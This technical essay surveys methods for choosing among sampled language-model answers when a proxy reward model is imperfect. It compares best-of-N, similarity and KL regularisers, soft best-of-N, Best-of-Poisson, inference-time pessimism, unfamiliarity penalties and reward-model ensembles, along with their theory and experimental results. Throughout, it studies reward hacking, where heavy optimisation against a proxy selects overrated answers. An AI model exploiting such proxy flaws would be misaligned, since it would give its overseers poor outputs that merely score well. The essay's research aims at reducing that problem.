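There are two possible reasons to choose a typical answer. First, an operator who stays near the reference policy avoids the unusual answers on which extremal Goodhart can make the proxy unreliable. Second, if many independent attempts at a question agree, the answer they share is more likely to be right.

Consensus and closeness would each add information that the proxy lacks. With consensus, similarity predicts quality, while with closeness it predicts how far the proxy can be trusted. Knowing how far to trust the proxy can change the choice even if typical answers are no better than others. Suppose that typical and unusual answers are equally good on average, but the proxy correlates with the true reward at 0.6 among typical answers and at 0.3 among unusual ones. An unusual answer with a standardised proxy reward of 2.5 then has an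 expected true reward of 0.75, while a typical answer with a proxy reward of 1.5 has one of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

Jinnai and colleagues describe their term as a measure of closeness. They prove that choosing the answer with the highest average similarity minimises the Wasserstein distance to the sampled answers. This distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the probability moved times the distance it travels. If a policy always returns one answer, the only way to do this is to move an equal share of the probability from that answer to each of the N samples, so the effort is the average distance from the answer to the samples.

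The proof shows only that the same number has two descriptions, so it doesn't settle the question. An operator who wanted to stay as close as possible to the reference policy would return a random candidate, because the outputs would then have exactly the reference policy's distribution. Always returning the most typical answer makes the outputs less varied.

If similarity measured only closeness, the most similar answer should be no better than a random one. In all 15 combinations of proxy and dataset that Ichihara and colleagues tested, it had a higher win rate against best-of-N than the random answer did. On helpfulness prompts with OASST, for example, the most similar answer won 41.4% of the time and the random answer 23.6%. The 15 comparisons aren't independent, because the five proxies on each dataset chose from the same candidates, but the direction was the same on all three datasets.

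Results from the stochastic version of the method support the same conclusion. This version penalises the distance between the whole distribution of outputs and the reference policy, so with a very large β it returns a random answer instead of the most typical one. In effect, it draws a candidate at random and exchanges it for another only if the gain in proxy reward exceeds β times the distance between them (own calculation). It therefore keeps outputs close to the reference policy without favouring typical answers. Its win rates stayed between 49.5% and 51.2% in all 15 combinations. With SHP-Large on harmlessness prompts, it won 51.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the original version.

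Consensus thus explains more of the measured gain than closeness does. Closeness could still matter under heavier optimisation against the proxy, where the top candidates are more unusual.

Researchers could separate the effects of consensus and closeness more directly by grouping candidates by proxy reward and checking whether typical answers in each group have higher gold rewards. Typical answers should be better at every level of proxy reward if consensus is responsible, but only among the highest-scoring candidates if closeness is. Questions that most samples get wrong would provide another test, because consensus then favours the wrong answer.

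### Why the answer's probability works poorly

The first version of the paper by Jinnai and colleagues included a second regulariser, based on KL divergence. For a rule that always returns a given answer, the KL divergence from the reference policy is −log p, where p is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer. The rule therefore picks the candidate with the highest

proxy reward + β·log p.

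In the first version of their paper, Jinnai and colleagues presented this as one of two useful variants. In the published version, they moved it to an appendix and called its overall improvement over best-of-N marginal.

They argue that KL divergence treats two sentences as entirely different even if they differ only in a contraction, such as "I will" and "I'll". In their data, an answer's log-probability was almost unrelated to its distance from the centre of the samples in embedding space, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.10, while the average similarity correlated with that distance at −0.56 to −0.85. They also note that estimating a KL divergence reliably takes a huge number of samples, but this doesn't affect the rule above, because the language model gives log p exactly.

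An answer's probability mostly reflects its length. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers are less probable than short ones. Ichihara and colleagues found correlations of −0.85 to −0.92 between an answer's length and its probability. The correlation between probability and gold reward was 0.09 on harmlessness prompts, −0.10 on helpfulness prompts and −0.22 on AlpacaFarm. Probability therefore adds little as a second predictor of gold reward, and on AlpacaFarm the more probable answers tended to have lower gold reward.

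Some of the KL variant's worst results came from the choice of β. With the two SHP models, it won only 14% to 26% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm and helpfulness prompts, fewer than a random answer would win. The smallest β that Ichihara and colleagues tested, 0.0001, was the best value for every proxy and dataset. Log-probabilities can differ by thousands between candidates, so even at this β the KL term can outweigh the reward if the reward model's scores cover a narrow range. A smaller β would have brought the win rate back towards 50%, though probably not much above it.

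Ichihara and colleagues also tried a regulariser based on an answer's length rather than its typicality. It subtracts β divided by the number of tokens in the answer, which mainly penalises very short answers. At β = 20, doubling an answer from 25 to 50 tokens adds 0.4 to its total, while going from 200 to 225 adds about 0.01 (own arithmetic). The reference policy gives short answers a higher probability, so this term shifts the choice towards answers that are less likely under that policy. The derivation of the rule adds a distance from a distribution that favours short answers, whereas an ordinary regulariser would subtract a distance.

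Over the 15 combinations, the length rule won 51.3% of comparisons on average, against 51.8% for the similarity term. Without the two harmlessness results at the lowest correlations, the length rule averages 50.8% and the similarity term 50.6% (own arithmetic). A regulariser can therefore help without keeping the output close to the reference policy. But part of the length rule's gain may come from bias in the gold model, because the rule favours long answers and the gold model may score them too highly.

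### Tuning β and the cost of comparing answers

The best β depends on the proxy's scale and on the prompts, so an operator has to choose it with labelled data. Jinnai and colleagues tested how much data this takes by choosing β using sets of 10 to 1,000 prompts. Ten prompts were enough to beat best-of-N and to find a β close to the best one.

Ten prompts are far too few to measure a difference of a few percentage points. They were probably enough to choose β because regularised selection beat best-of-N over a wide range of values, so an inaccurate choice did little harm. When the proxy's correlation with the true objective is 0.6 or higher, ten prompts are too few to show whether regularisation helps at all, and leaving β at zero is simpler.

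The labelling effort also depends on the number of candidates. Scoring all 128 answers to ten prompts takes 1,280 gold labels. An operator who relies on human raters can avoid most of this labelling by first running the rule with every value of β, which needs no labels, and then having people rate only the answers that at least one value selects. This leaves few answers to rate because the choice for a prompt usually changes only a few times as β rises. In the example with five summaries, it changed twice.

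Jinnai and colleagues name speed as a critical limitation because the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, N. With 128 candidates there are 8,128 pairs, and with 1,024 there are 523,776. At N = 128, however, the comparisons took about 2 seconds on their hardware, while generating the answers took 134 seconds. If comparison time grows with N² and generation time with N, the two become equal only at about 8,600 candidates (own arithmetic).

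For cosine similarity, the operator does not need pairwise comparisons. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, an answer's average similarity to all candidates equals the dot product of its embedding with the average embedding. The operator can therefore compute that average once and compare each candidate with it, so the work grows in proportion to N (own calculation). The work still grows quadratically for measures that take two texts together as input, such as some metrics for translation quality.

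## Is it better to select less or to select differently?

Regularised selection keeps all the candidates but changes which one is chosen. An operator who distrusts a proxy can also keep its ranking but select less, either by drawing fewer candidates or by sometimes accepting a lower-scoring one. In the five-summary example, best-of-5 gives a true reward of 6, best-of-3 gives an average of 6.5, and the similarity term with β = 20 gives 8. Drawing fewer candidates can at most reach the peak of the existing curve. Accepting lower-scoring candidates can sometimes exceed that peak, but it still relies on the proxy's ranking. Selecting differently can raise the whole curve, but only if the operator has information that the proxy lacks.

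In the normal baseline, more candidates help whenever ρ is positive, so a low correlation alone isn't a reason to select less. Selecting less improves the answers only if the true objective starts to fall beyond some number of candidates.

### Finding the peak with gold labels

*HedgeTune*, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, finds the best N from a sample of answers that have both proxy and gold scores. It converts each proxy reward to its quantile u and solves for the N at which the average true reward stops rising:

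∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N·log u is positive for quantiles u above e^(−1/N) and negative below it. At N = 10, the sign changes at about the 90th percentile (my calculation). More selection therefore helps as long as the answers above that point have a higher weighted average of true reward than those below it.

This search works reliably only if the curve has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state that it does for any bounded, non-negative true reward, provided that stronger selection always shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way, as a larger N does. As stated, their theorem is too broad. Suppose that 20% of answers are right in the lower half of proxy scores, 80% between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 20% between the 90th and 99.9th, and 80% above that. Accuracy then rises to 56% at N = 3, falls to 23% around N = 45 and climbs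 to 77% by N = 3,000 (own calculation). A calibration curve that turns at most once does guarantee a single peak, and this is the condition in the theorem by Gui and colleagues.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relation. With the top 5% reversed, from about N = 50 onwards, a tuned rule gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N at the same N, though not necessarily more than plain best-of-N at its best N.

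The second setting used small proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, in some cases with 25% label noise. Tuning avoided the downturn in every case that had one. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting was no selection.

The main cost is the gold labels, as with the held-out cap on N that Gui and colleagues tested.

### Choosing among good candidates at random

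The tuned rule in the first experiment was soft best-of-N. It draws N candidates and picks each one with a probability proportional to

exp(λ · proxy reward).

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the five summaries, the best λ is about 0.65. The rule then returns D 75% of the time and C 20% of the time. Its average true reward is 6.3 (own arithmetic), which is better than best-of-5 but not better than best-of-3.

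The best λ is the one at which the proxy and true reward have zero covariance across the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of being picked. If the rewards are jointly normal and ρ is positive, this covariance never reaches zero, so any softening reduces the gain (own calculation).

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with a language model judging harmlessness. With the weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening the selection reduced the damage. But replacing the weak model with the strong one would have helped far more, because harmlessness scores with the weak model all lay roughly between 0.48 and 0.52, while the strong model raised them from about 0.5 to above 0.8.

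Aminian and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how far each rule falls short of the best possible policy. In some cases the bound for soft best-of-N is lower than the one for best-of-N, but a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the actual shortfall is smaller.

Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson* as a simpler alternative with one setting instead of two. For each prompt, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. Averaging N·u^(N−1) over these draws gives the density

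(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1)).

Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average proxy quantile. Plain best-of-N is also close to the minimum. At N = 4, its KL divergence is 0.64 nats, compared with 0.62 for the optimum (own arithmetic). The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, while N has to be a whole number.

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty can also amount to selecting less. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on a policy's KL divergence from its starting point, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. They warn that this result may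 be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### Inference-time pessimism

Later work questions whether KL divergence is the right quantity to penalise. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use chi-squared divergence instead, in a method they call inference-time pessimism. It works in two steps:

- Draw N candidates and find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, (proxy reward − τ)/β) equals 1.
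- Go through a second batch of candidates, accept each with a probability proportional to its excess over τ, and return the first one accepted.

Under the linear rule, an answer twice as far above the threshold is twice as likely to be accepted. Under soft best-of-N, the odds grow exponentially with the difference in score. The linear rule limits how much more likely selection can make any single answer, and so limits how much a rare, badly overrated answer can contribute.

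The theory uses two quantities. The mean squared error, ε², is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's answers. Coverage, C, measures how far the reference policy is from a better policy that the operator would like to match. It is the average, over the better policy's answers, of the ratio of each answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy. For a policy that picks at random from the best 1% of answers, C is 100.

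Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than √(C·ε²) relative to the better policy. Inference-time pessimism with a well-chosen β achieves a loss of this order. Best-of-N, even with the best N, guarantees only a loss of order (C·ε²)^(1/3), and in some cases its loss is that large. Cutting ε to an eighth would divide the first bound by eight but the second only by four (own arithmetic). Best-of-N nearly achieves the √(C·ε²) rate if the better policy makes no answer more than about C times as likely as the base model does, as in the example of the best 1%.

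Unlike the correlation, the mean squared error depends on the proxy's scale. If an operator first applies the best linear rescaling to the proxy, the remaining error is 1 − ρ² times the true reward's variance. This factor is 0.91 at ρ = 0.3, 0.51 at ρ = 0.7 and still 0.10 at ρ = 0.95.

An error of this size can lead to very bad outcomes if it is concentrated on the highest-scoring answers. If proxy scores are normally distributed and nothing is known about the true reward except ρ, best-of-N is guaranteed to beat a random choice on average only when ρ exceeds 0.42 at N = 4, 0.76 at N = 16 and 0.95 at N = 128 (own calculation). Squared-error theory has to allow for such cases, so it is much more pessimistic about best-of-N than the normal baseline.

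On grade-school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that as N grew, best-of-N improved and then got worse, while inference-time pessimism maintained its performance. Pessimism sometimes beat best-of-N even at the N where best-of-N did best, but according to *From Curiosity to Caution*, it struggled to do so for most combinations of policy and reward model. Its main benefit is therefore that setting N too high does little harm to performance.

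### A ceiling for rules that use only the proxy score

Inference-time pessimism penalises departures from the reference policy but doesn't change the ranking of the candidates. Like best-of-N, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, it makes answers with higher proxy rewards more likely to be chosen. Any such rule is equivalent to a mixture of rules that each pick at random from a top share of answers, ranked by proxy reward. None can therefore achieve a higher average true reward than picking at random from whichever single top share works best (own calculation).

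The table applies four rules to proxy A from the earlier example, which gives its top 1% of scores mostly to wrong answers. The calculation assumes evenly spread proxy scores and a very large pool of candidates for every rule except best-of-N (own arithmetic).

| Rule, at its best setting | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights, as in soft best-of-N | 74% |
| Best-of-N with nine or ten candidates | 75% |
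| Linear weights, as in inference-time pessimism | 77% |
| Random choice from the top 14% of scores | 79% |

The choice of rule makes a difference of only five percentage points. To get above 79%, the operator would need either gold labels that reveal the defect, so they can skip the top 1%, or a second signal that identifies the overrated answers.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. It uses the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for tails, to measure how the highest proxy scores are distributed. The method moves towards linear weights when many candidates score close to the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail, and towards exponential weights when high scores are rare. Hsu, Lei and Chen report that it matched or beat fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. It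 reached higher peaks than inference-time pessimism and avoided the downturns of best-of-N.

The method is convenient because it needs no gold labels, but that is also a reason to doubt it. A heavy tail of proxy scores doesn't necessarily mean a heavy tail of errors, since many high-scoring candidates may simply be good. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the spread of the highest proxy scores was worse than guessing at predicting where a cap on N would help.

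In the main experiments, Hsu and colleagues set the midpoint between the two kinds of weights at the median prompt, so about half of the prompts get the more cautious treatment however good the proxy is. The estimate can also be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A penalty that depends on something other than the score can change the ranking. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers each answer's score by a measure of how unfamiliar the answer is. The researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the reference policy. Its predictions are accurate on similar answers and poor on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error can serve as the penalty. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no gold labels.

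They trained the penalty on answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K, then tested it on new GSM8K problems and on two harder benchmarks. The table shows the share of correct answers. The first column of results shows the best an operator could have done with the proxy by choosing N perfectly.

| Task | Proxy alone, best N | Proxy alone, N = 512 | Proxy and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
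|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, changing the ranking worked better than choosing N perfectly. On the two harder benchmarks, adding the penalty to the proxy at N = 512 did worse than stopping at the proxy's best N, but using the penalty alone did at least as well as stopping there. This fits the two-predictor calculation in the previous section, where the best weight on the second predictor grows as the proxy gets worse.

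Part of the gain may come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 1.7%, low enough that many of the selected responses may have had no readable final answer. If so, a penalty on unfamiliar answers would help more on tasks with a strict format than on open-ended ones, where an unusual answer can be the best one.

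The choice of features also matters. Training the network to predict a random network's features instead gave at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features in the same test.

An older way to detect uncertain scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. If five models gave summary D scores of 12, 11, 9, 7 and 6, its average would still be 9, but its lowest score would be 6. A rule that ranks candidates by lowest score would prefer summary C if all five models gave it a 7. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested this rule and another that subtracts a multiple of the variance between models from the average score. Both largely removed the downturn in best-of-N, including with noisy labels, where simple averaging had failed.

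However, disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state this limitation in their paper's title, which says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### The case for best-of-N when win rate is the goal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error is the wrong way to judge best-of-N. Multiplying all proxy scores by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N selects. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so the size of a true reward may have little meaning. Block also co-wrote the paper on inference-time pessimism.

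They measure performance by the win rate instead of the average true reward. The win rate is the probability that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measure the proxy's error by the pairwise error ε_pw instead of squared error. The pairwise error is the probability that the proxy and true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better. Without ties, it is 1 minus the pairwise accuracy.

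Their first theorem bounds how far the win rate of best-of-N can fall below that of any better policy. Up to a constant, the loss is at most

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + (a coverage term that shrinks as N grows).

The coverage term measures how much of the better policy's probability lies on answers it makes far more likely than the reference policy does. A second theorem shows that every method loses nearly as much in some cases. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N therefore has the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the loss from inference-time pessimism exceeds that of their own method by an arbitrarily large factor.

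These theorems don't rule out a downturn, since the first term of the bound grows with N. To avoid it, Sriraman and Block propose the last rule in the table for proxy A, which picks at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. Its bound has M in place of the N in the best-of-N bound, so drawing more candidates no longer weakens the guarantee, though the operator still has to choose M.

The guarantee is also weak for realistic reward models. At ρ = 0.7, the normal conversion gives a pairwise error of 25%. With 16 candidates, N·ε_pw is then 4, which rules nothing out because a win rate can't fall by more than 1 (own arithmetic). The theorems show that best-of-N is hard to improve on in the worst case, but they don't show that it works well at a given correlation.

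Win rate is a more lenient measure because a terrible answer counts as one loss, just as a slightly worse one does. This leniency makes no difference for right-or-wrong answers, where win rate rises with accuracy. With proxy A, best-of-256 would have a win rate of only 33% against a random answer (own arithmetic).

### Low, middling and high correlations

When the within-prompt correlation is about 0.6 or more, plain best-of-N is the natural choice. In tests by Ichihara and colleagues, adding a similarity term at these correlations changed almost nothing, and softening the selection would lose part of the gain unless the true reward falls at large N. A rare defect can still appear among the top scores, so an operator who wants a very large N should check the selected answers.

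A correlation between about 0.3 and 0.5 isn't enough to decide between selecting less and selecting differently. A second signal may add a little, and selecting less helps only if the proxy has a downturn within the range of N in use. Labels on held-out prompts can show whether it does. If labels are unavailable, a moderate N is the safer choice, because each further doubling of N adds little under the normal baseline.

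When the correlation is below about 0.2, the evidence favours changing the ranking over selecting less. Regularised selection succeeded most clearly at correlations of 0.09 and 0.14, and the unfamiliarity penalty worked best when used without the proxy on the task where the proxy failed most badly. Selecting less with such a proxy mostly moves the result back towards a random answer. If the correlation is negative, the operator shouldn't select by the proxy at all.

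These recommendations combine results from different experiments. Jinnai and colleagues measured correlations but compared regularised selection with best-of-N at a fixed number of candidates, not at its best N. *From Curiosity to Caution* includes the best N but doesn't relate the results to a measured within-prompt correlation. No published test appears to compare a tuned N, soft best-of-N, a similarity term and an unfamiliarity penalty on the same candidates while varying ρ. Such a test would have to choose every setting on separate prompts, because a method with more settings to tune has more chances to look good by luck.
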